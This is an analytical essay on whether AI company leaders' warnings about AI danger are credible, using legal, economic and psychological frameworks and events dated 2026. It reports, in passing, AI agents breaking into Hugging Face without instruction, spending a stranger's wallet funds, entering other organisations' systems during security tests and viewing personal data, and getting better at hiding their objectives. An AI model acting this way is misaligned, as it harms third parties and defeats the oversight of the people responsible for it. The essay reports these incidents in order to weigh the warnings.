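A warning is good evidence of danger if the speaker would probably have kept quiet had the danger been slight. That depends on what the speaker gains or loses by warning. Browne's 1997 speech brought BP influence as well as criticism from other oil companies, so his listeners had reasons both to trust him and to doubt him. People who hear AI executives' warnings are in a similar position.

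### Statements against interest

American courts generally refuse hearsay, a statement someone made outside court that a lawyer offers as proof of its content. The speaker may have lied or made a mistake, and the other side cannot cross-examine them. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes some exceptions when the speaker cannot or will not testify. One covers a statement so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

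In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception. A deputy sheriff had stopped Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. Harris admitted carrying it and told a federal agent that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent repeated Harris's confession in court.

The justices ruled that the exception covers only the particular remarks that hurt the speaker. Harris gave up his only possible defence when he admitted that he knew about the cocaine, but he may have hoped for a shorter sentence when he named Williamson as the owner. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote. Harris had done this in his first account, and he later admitted inventing its Cuban supplier and the delivery to a dumpster.

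Four justices would have excluded the whole confession. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that Harris had been caught with the drugs, so he had little to lose by admitting he was involved.

AI executives' warnings often contain a similar mixture of statements that could hurt their companies and statements that could not. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too, an admission that could hurt the company. His candour about the incidents is no reason to believe his argument that coordinated pacing need not deprive developers of their commercial advantage, which was not damaging to Anthropic. Ginsburg's objection applies to OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was already investigating.

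AI developers are most believable by the courts' standard when they admit something specific, such as that OpenAI's model took hospital data or that Anthropic's biological weapons filters had a gap. A regulator or a plaintiff could use either admission. Nobody could sue the signers of the 2023 extinction statement for what it says, and it's unclear whether signing hurt them in any way.

### Cheap talk

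Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. They showed that the receiver can learn more when their interests are more alike. When their interests differ, the sender can credibly say only that the truth lies within a range.

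Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, gives a version of the model that is simple enough to work out by hand. Applied to AI, it might go like this. A danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants to respond exactly as strongly as the danger deserves. The company knows the true value but wants a response that is stronger by an amount *b*, perhaps because alarm makes its product look powerful. If the public believed exact figures, the company would overstate them, so the public does not believe exact figures. The company can still name a range, and the boundaries between ranges have to satisfy this equation:

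next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4*b*

If *b* is 0.1, there can be only one boundary between 0 and 1, at 0.3. The company can credibly say that the danger is below 0.3 or above it, and the public responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by lying. If *b* is 0.01, the company can distinguish up to seven ranges. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the public learns nothing.

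An interested executive's broad claim therefore deserves more trust than the number attached to it. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% is better evidence that he thinks the danger is serious than that he would put it at 10% and not 5%.

Executives and the public have nearly the same interest in avoiding extinction, because the executives would die too. They differ over how much risk is worth taking, since the executives receive more of the profit. This leaves some room for honest cheap talk. But nobody can measure *b*, the gap between their interests, for a real company, or even be sure of its direction. A company that fears regulation, for example, wants the public to respond less strongly than the danger deserves, so it would understate the danger.

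Someone who always wants the same outcome may still give useful information when comparing two things. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and does not mind which one the buyer chooses, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. This advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An AI company could also rank two dangers honestly if it did not care which one people feared more. But if one of the dangers is already leading to lawsuits, the company probably does care.

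Other people can check some of the experiments and transcripts that AI developers publish, so these are not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research come close to verifiable disclosure. A reader can learn from them without trusting OpenAI's motives, but still has to ask what OpenAI left out.

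### Costly signals

People can also make themselves believable by giving up time, effort or money. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful. If less able people find studying harder, many of them will decide that a degree is not worth the effort, so employers can take a degree as a sign of ability.

A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere sender would lose too much by making. The loss has to be harder to bear for an insincere sender than for a sincere one. A rich company could spend a million dollars promoting a false warning as easily as a true one, so the expense alone would prove little about the company's sincerity.

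*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the same four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, written for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

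| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A developer publicly commits to testing its models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does afterwards | A developer builds expensive facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does in the meantime | A data centre operator agrees to keep accounts of how its AI chips are used |
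| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | A developer invests in models whose workings people can interpret |

A public commitment constrains a company only if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic loosened its safety pledge in 2026 and now promises only to match its competitors' efforts, according to The Next Web. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model as an instalment cost. Amodei has called that decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

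Quek's example of a reducible cost, the least obvious of the four, is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The effort of packing is wasted if the person stays, but it makes leaving easier. Research into interpretable models is similar, because it is more useful to a developer that intends to check its models than to one that does not.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, then rated how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. The threat's cost to that country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, people found a threat with a cost of 10 convincing, but one with a cost of 2 no more credible than one with no cost. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low.

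The countries were imaginary, and carrying out a threat is different from telling the truth about a danger. But if people judge companies the same way, a modest safety pledge will persuade hardly anyone.

Even a warning that badly hurts the speaker's own interests shows only that the speaker is sincere. But AI developers' sincere beliefs are some evidence, because developers see things that the public cannot. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that they work with new models weeks before release and have early training data on later models months in advance.

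### How much should a warning change a listener's mind?

A calculation can show how much the speaker's incentives matter. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a danger is serious. If it is serious, a company will warn about it with probability 0.8. Suppose also that warnings are good for business, so the company would warn with probability 0.5 even if the danger were slight. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger is serious, once the company has warned, is:

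(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.41

Now suppose that warning would hurt the company, so it would warn about a slight danger with a probability of only 0.1. A warning in the same words then raises the listener's estimate to 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.77.

Some sincere companies would probably stay silent too if warning did them serious harm. If a company facing a serious danger warned with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, the probability of serious danger given a warning would be about 0.63, still well above 0.41.

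Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if the speakers reached their views separately. With three independent companies that all profit from warning, the listener replaces 0.8 with 0.8³ and 0.5 with 0.5³, and the result is about 0.64. If two of the companies copy the third, their warnings add no evidence, and the result stays at 0.41.

The leaders of the main AI developers fall between these cases. They work at rival companies and have seen different models. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the same sentence in 2023, and Amodei's rivals endorsed his September 2026 essay within days. Altman's first warning, in 2015, came the year after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same danger. The executives may also share a motive. If warnings help OpenAI's business, they may well help Anthropic's too, so both companies might warn about a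 slight danger without either copying the other. Counting each signature as separate evidence therefore exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

The same calculation shows why a listener could learn almost nothing from a tobacco executive's denial. The companies wanted people to keep smoking whether or not cigarettes caused cancer. Suppose an executive would be certain to deny a slight danger and would deny a serious one with probability 0.99. A listener who started at 0.3 should still be at about 0.3 after the denial. Cheap talk can be worthless when the sender always wants the same response, which Wolitzky gives as a standard case.

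A smoker who took comfort from the denials must have assumed that the executives would have admitted the danger if it were real. The Frank Statement encouraged that assumption by saying that the companies accepted responsibility for people's health.

A warning can also be uninformative. If an AI company would warn with probability 0.8 however small the danger, its warning should still leave the listener's estimate at 0.3. Tobacco executives denied danger and AI executives announce it, but the disanalogy argument also needs some reason to think that AI executives would not say the same things about a safe product.

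### Stealing thunder

A defence lawyer whose client has a criminal record will sometimes mention it before the prosecutor can, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested it on college students, 257 of whom followed a simulated assault trial and 148 a simulated negligence trial. Some students never received the damaging evidence, some heard it first from the opposing side, and some heard it first from the side it hurt. In both trials, the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because students then found that side more credible. Kipling Williams told Purdue News that jurors also assume the news can't be so bad if the lawyer is willing to mention it.

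The tactic can also help companies. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments in which consumers trusted a company more when it disclosed its own bad news than when somebody else did, but only if the company already had a poor reputation.

Confessing usually makes people seem only slightly more trustworthy. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, combined six experiments involving 1,573 students and found an effect of *r* = 0.13, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their main experiment, a politician's team had accepted a prohibited donation. Students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when a committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 when he also explained why he was confessing.

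AI developers may gain some trust when they report their models' misbehaviour and explain why they think openness matters, but this might not make people more worried about AI. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that mock jurors reinterpreted evidence against a defendant as less damaging when the defence had volunteered it. By analogy, someone who hears about blackmail experiments from Anthropic itself may conclude that the company has the problem under control. If so, disclosure would improve Anthropic's reputation while making the danger seem smaller.

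Confession works as a tactic only while the audience does not notice it. Dolnik and colleagues found that it stopped working once the opposing lawyer told jurors about it. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that organisations' disclosures also lost their advantage when people saw an intent to persuade. Critics have told the public for years that AI companies' warnings are marketing, so many people may already discount them. That could be unfair to a sincere company, because the experiments measured how audiences react to a confession, not whether the person confessing is honest.

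### Can a biased speaker be right?

Even if Altman had signed the extinction statement only to sell ChatGPT, AI could still be as dangerous as the statement implied. Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's motives is a mistake that Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* calls the circumstantial ad hominem. The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it.

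The origin of a claim matters when the listener has little other evidence. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on when it is legitimate to judge a claim by its origin, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't check all the positions it has examined, but we trust its moves because we know how it searches. Similarly, people who can't inspect an unreleased model have to consider how its developer came to call it dangerous.

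In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes arguments that infer that a belief is probably true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. Many AI researchers have become frightened, and one explanation is that they have seen frightening things. Klement adds that such an argument can fail if there is a better explanation of how the belief arose. Anthropic, for example, may attract people who were already afraid of AI.

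Exposing the motive behind a warning weakens it as evidence but doesn't show that the warning is false. In the example above, a listener who thought the warning hurt the speaker's interests and then learns that it serves them should lower their estimate from 0.77 to 0.41. Even a listener who decides that the warning is worthless should return to their starting estimate of 0.3, not to zero. The motive doesn't affect evidence that the listener can check independently.

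People with less to gain from the warnings have also issued them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, stayed out of the big technology companies and in 2023 became one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and capitalism, says there is some sense in listening to people like him instead of chief executives, though it also argues that a conflict of interest does not by itself discredit anyone. Bengio has a reputation to protect, but he does not need customers to think that a particular company's model is powerful, so his warnings cannot be explained as advertising for ChatGPT or Claude.

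Experts outside the frontier developers don't all agree with Bengio. LeCun dismissed the danger while he worked at Meta and still dismisses it now that he has left, so loyalty to Meta does not explain his view. In the 2022 survey, the typical researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which is far lower than some of the warnings imply but far too high to ignore.

Independent experts also tend to know less about the newest models than the people who build them. One remedy is to give outsiders access, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood concluded that OpenAI's agents had rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Investigators who only wanted to spread alarm would have had little reason to report that.

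## Are the warnings a way to sell AI?

Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Critics have argued since at least 2023 that AI executives talk about catastrophe for this reason, to make their technology seem more valuable. If they are right, the warnings are a kind of advertising and tell the public little about the danger. This hype critique explains some of Anthropic's publicity quite well, but it is poor at predicting which companies warn and when.

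### How a warning can advertise a product

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to complain about critics, not companies. Some critics believe everything a seller claims about a product and present the promise as a threat, so they publicise the thing they attack. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of Facebook's "mind-control ray". People who accuse Facebook of controlling minds repeat what its investors most want to hear, that its advertisements can make anybody buy anything. Vinsel later discussed AI in the same terms on Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

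The companies selling AI issue the alarming claims about it themselves. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the May 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

The writer Brian Chau, quoted in Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), explained how warnings might help sell AI. In his account, nobody would believe OpenAI if it called itself exciting and innovative. If it says that its products might take over the world, it sounds self-critical, and listeners conclude for themselves that it must be exciting and innovative. Chau's version of the argument is the strongest because it explains why an advertiser would prefer a warning to a boast. Buyers dismiss boasts because any company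 can make them, but a warning looks like a statement against the company's own interest, which people tend to trust.

Alexander could not decide whether this was too cynical. OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015, but it had also started the kind of race safety researchers most wanted to avoid.

By 2026, critics could point to warnings that came shortly before fundraising. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, 17 days after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology". The magazine called the essay "a pitch deck too", since investors who read that a technology is the most consequential in history will want to own some of it. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, called the headlines about Anthropic's June statement on pausing "free marketing" before its share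 offering. He also thinks the danger is mostly invented, and that executives use it to make "software automation" look more capable than it is.

### Which companies should be warning?

Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos all played down the danger of AI for years, although their companies profit from it. If warnings of danger helped sell AI, we would expect most such companies to give them. Nvidia's market value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so Huang evidently didn't need to warn of catastrophe to sell chips.

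Defenders of the critique can limit it to companies that are losing money. These companies have to persuade investors that they will profit later, and describing AI as world-changing helps them do that. Nvidia and Microsoft have less need to persuade investors because they already earn large profits. The narrower critique fits Anthropic and OpenAI, but it fits Google DeepMind less well, because DeepMind's leaders also give warnings even though Google funds it.

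The warnings may also put off more people than they attract. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders told people AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed it. The piece doesn't measure sales, but it suggests that any advertising effect works mainly on investors and corporate buyers, who can hope to own or use powerful AI, and not on people who expect it to take their jobs.

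### Do the warnings come when companies need money?

The 17-day gap between the essay and the funding round is weak evidence that the essay was meant to attract investors. Anthropic issues warnings and raises money so often that nearly any funding round would follow some warning fairly closely. A $30 billion investment also usually takes longer than 17 days to negotiate, so many of the investors had probably decided to invest before the essay appeared.

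The same method gives the opposite answer for OpenAI. Altman published his optimistic essay "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round.

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering to the American securities regulator. Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reports that OpenAI submitted its own paperwork that month, but that Altman then put off the offering. Ingham adds that in May Altman had withdrawn an earlier warning about mass job losses and admitted to being "pretty wrong".

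| When the company needed or sought money | What it was saying | Does this fit the critique? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, October 2024 | Altman predicts an age of abundance | No |
| Anthropic raises $30 billion, February 2026 | Amodei warns that humanity may not be mature enough for AI | Yes |
| Anthropic submits a draft for its share offering, 1 June 2026 | Three days later, it says the world should have the option to pause | Yes |
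| OpenAI submits its own draft, June 2026 | Altman withdraws his warning about jobs in May, then calls in June for a body that could slow AI | Partly |
| OpenAI postpones its offering, September 2026 | Altman supports a slower pace | No |

Five hand-picked events are enough to show that no simple rule holds, though they are not a proper sample. The critique fits Anthropic better than it fits OpenAI, but only loosely, because Amodei also warns when his company isn't raising money.

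Critics reply that Altman's talk of doom in the early years helped a small laboratory attract investors, engineers and attention, and that he dropped it once OpenAI had all three and the talk was likely to attract only regulators. This explains his softer tone in 2024 and 2025 reasonably well, but not his first warnings, which he made before OpenAI existed, or the ones he made in 2026. A critic could add that he needed the warnings again to sell shares, but he postponed the sale in the same week that he backed Amodei's call to slow down. With enough additions like this, the theory would fit any tone at any date and so predict nothing.

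### The model that Anthropic would not sell to everyone

Claude Mythos Preview is the best single case for the critique. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release it generally because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave a few major technology companies access so that they could repair their software first, as the think tank IAPS describes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

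The Mythos launch was very good publicity for Anthropic. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger, and the White House considered rules for releasing new models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that large companies and governments were clamouring for access. By the time Anthropic filed its draft IPO documents in June, investors valued it more highly than OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

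Insurance Journal reported in May that security specialists were reacting more calmly than governments, and that some thought the wider response was overblown. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had published an explainer video days after the announcement, was accused of alarmism. He answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50".

If the warning was only a sales pitch, independent testers should have found a weaker model than Anthropic described. In June the research organisation Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means working out exactly what input will make the program crash or obey the attacker. Most of the coverage had mixed these two skills together.

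Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws held up. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others on tests that both models had nearly mastered, which were too easy to show which model was better.

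The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use, so the organisations may have found more because they were searching more. Earlier models were already good at this work. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better than the earlier tools at finding problems.

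Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that, overall, the model's abilities were not just hype. It thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, which both save human reviewers a lot of time.

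In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute agreed, calling the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A newer version later became the first model to complete all the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Anthropic was mostly right about the danger, but one of its most quotable figures, the "thousands" of flaws found, was weak evidence. That number depends on how much is spent on the search as well as on the model. This slightly supports the critics, because an advertiser would also choose the number that sounds best.

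Anthropic had kept the model away from nearly all potential attackers, so the lack of a disaster in the first month doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated. If a precaution works, the danger will look exaggerated afterwards. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

The restriction doesn't prove what Anthropic's motives were either. Anthropic lost sales by holding back its strongest model, which suggests it was sincere. But luxury brands also limit supply to attract buyers, and Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, about nine weeks after the announcement.

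### How investors reacted to the call to slow down

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday, 12 September 2026, so investors could first react on Monday. The S&P 500 index of large American companies closed down 0.48% that day and its technology sector down 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell further, with Nvidia losing 3.3%, AMD 4%, and Micron and Sandisk about 5% each, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

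Shares in some of the largest buyers of chips rose instead. That morning Alphabet, which owns Google, was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria's explanation was that if AI stops improving quickly, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they have, whereas Nvidia needs them to keep building. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no company had announced a halt to training.

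Oil was also above $100 a barrel that day, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days, so nobody can say how much of the overall fall was due to the essay. But oil and interest rates don't easily explain why chipmakers and their customers moved in opposite directions.

If the simplest version of the critique were right, a warning that AI is becoming alarmingly powerful should have raised the share price of Nvidia, which sells the equipment for making it. Instead, investors pushed the price down in September. But they were reacting to a proposal to build AI more slowly, and the critics mostly have in mind warnings that ask for very little, such as Amodei's January essay. The September fall can't show how such warnings affect a company's value.

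Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, so the immediate losses fell on their suppliers' shareholders. Alphabet's shares were up slightly that morning, even though Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had endorsed the essay.

### Two share offerings

In an interview published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Given everything happening with safety, he said, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". If talk of danger reliably attracted investors, that September would have been a very good time to sell shares.

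Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. The Next Web had mentioned reports in June that OpenAI was missing some of its own targets for revenue and users, though its finance chief insisted that demand was strong. Share prices were falling and interest rates were about to rise. A chief executive who has to postpone an offering would rather blame safety than sales, so his explanation could be marketing. Even then, he would be using safety to excuse a delay, not to attract buyers.

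Anthropic went ahead, and its prospectus became public on 26 October. The document warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Among other things, Anthropic tells investors that:

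- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including its safety research, so the company could lose sight of its own operations.
- Its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they are aligned.
- A catastrophe could exceed what any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

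According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the filing also discloses that four Anthropic models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic admits that its need to build the best models could conflict with safety, because capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" protective measures.

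This part of a prospectus is an odd place for a sales pitch, although Bode expected doomsday talk to help sell these shares. American law lets investors sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. The warnings protect Anthropic much as warning labels protected cigarette makers, because a shareholder who loses money will struggle to argue that the company didn't mention the danger.

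For the same reason, the filing is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Including a warning costs a company almost nothing, while leaving one out could be expensive. The section's length also proves little. It has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Mills also gives 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. The specific admissions are more informative. A lawyer could have protected the company with general language about misuse and accidents, and didn't need to make up an incident in which a model went through a stranger's personal information.

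### Were the executives' forecasts inflated?

Bode's version of the critique depends on AI being much less capable than executives say. The writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that most people had expected too little progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. Things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

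The experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd also underestimated progress. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

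A harsher assessment, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed 12 prominent predictions in August 2026. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

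The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true late as a failure, while Todd measures how late it was. Anthropic's prospectus says that its models now write a large and growing share of the company's code, so Amodei predicted the right trend but set the date too early. The critics have found a real bias, since executives err towards early dates, which suits a company raising money. But the executives' dates were only months too early, while most independent forecasters' dates were too late by a larger margin.

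A larger prediction can soon be tested. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of this timeline.

All of these forecasts concern what AI can do, so Todd's scores support the claim that the product is powerful but don't test whether it is deadly. An executive can be right about how quickly AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

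### Warnings that are both sincere and good for business

Some of AI companies' warnings could help sell their products, but others describe defects. A sports car maker, similarly, may be happy for people to say that its cars are dangerously fast, but not that the brakes fail. When Anthropic says that Mythos can break into almost anything, it is describing a strength that buyers may want. When OpenAI reports that an agent spent money from a stranger's wallet, or Anthropic tells investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, the company is describing a defect that no business wants in an assistant.

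The hype critique explains warnings about a model's power much better than warnings about its defects. A listener therefore has more reason to look for independent tests when a company says its new model is too powerful to release than when it admits that the model disobeyed.

The critique can also hold even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers of the extinction statement to people shouting "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing, but he told PopSci, "They mean well. Most of them." The New Republic called hypocrisy too easy an explanation, because a company that stopped developing AI would lose its staff and investors to competitors that didn't.

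Commercial interest could still influence which sincere warnings the public hears. Suppose a company's researchers have twenty fears. The ones that make the product sound impressive are likely to become essays and interviews, and the others may stay in technical reports. The public then gets a distorted picture of what the researchers fear, even though nobody at the company has said anything false.

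Even if the critics were right about every warning, AI developers would be guilty of exaggerating a danger, whereas cigarette makers hid one. Exaggerated warnings can still lead to public doubt, because people remember them. LeCun, for example, answered Amodei's September essay with a jibe about the supposedly dangerous model of 2019.

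## Are the warnings a way to keep out competitors?

A warning can help bring about a law that hurts some companies more than others. Critics accuse Altman and Amodei of warning about AI to get regulations that keep out competitors. Rival cigarette makers made a similar accusation against Philip Morris over the 2009 tobacco law. The accusation fits the licences that Altman proposed in 2023 better than it fits most later proposals, which spare small developers. AI companies have also put a good deal of effort into weakening rules, which makes those rules less likely to keep competitors out.

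### How a company can profit from regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly in its favour. He said a powerful industry would want rules rather than government money because new companies would set up to share the money, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out saves the benefit for existing companies. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since 1938.

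Stigler tested part of this theory on truck weight limits. Every American state had them in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railways carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. States with many farm trucks or good roads also tended to allow heavier ones. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. The limits therefore seem to have protected both the roads and the railways.

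*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. While reviewing proposed regulations for a federal council he joined in 1976, Bruce Yandle found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. His title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the rule addressed a serious public concern, such as alcohol.

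The Baptists are sincere, and the law may reduce drinking. So proving that Amodei believes his warnings would not refute the charge that his company profits from them, because he could be sincere like the Baptists and still profit like the bootleggers.

### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

A company can gain from its rivals' difficulties without driving them out of business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it is better to compete with high-cost companies than with low-cost ones.

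Suppose testing and audits cost an AI developer of any size $20 million a year. This figure is invented, but it illustrates how much the effect on competition depends on which developers have to pay.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Cost if the rule covers everyone | $20 million, or 0.2% of revenue | $20 million, or 40% of revenue |
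| Cost if the rule starts at $500 million of revenue | $20 million, or 0.2% of revenue | Nothing |

If the small developer was making a profit of $10 million, a rule that covers everyone turns it into a loss of $10 million, and the company closes. Suppose the large developer then wins all of its customers and keeps half of the extra $50 million as profit. It has paid $20 million and gained $25 million, so it is $5 million better off. An article on the economics site ProMarket describes how compliance costs hurt every company, but the survivors pick up the customers of those that fail. *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2016) showed that a company can profit from such a rise in costs even when its own costs rise by more than its rivals' do.

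There is some evidence that regulation works this way. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to estimate compliance costs from American regulations issued between 1970 and 2018. When those costs increased, sales, employment and profitability fell at small companies and rose at large ones.

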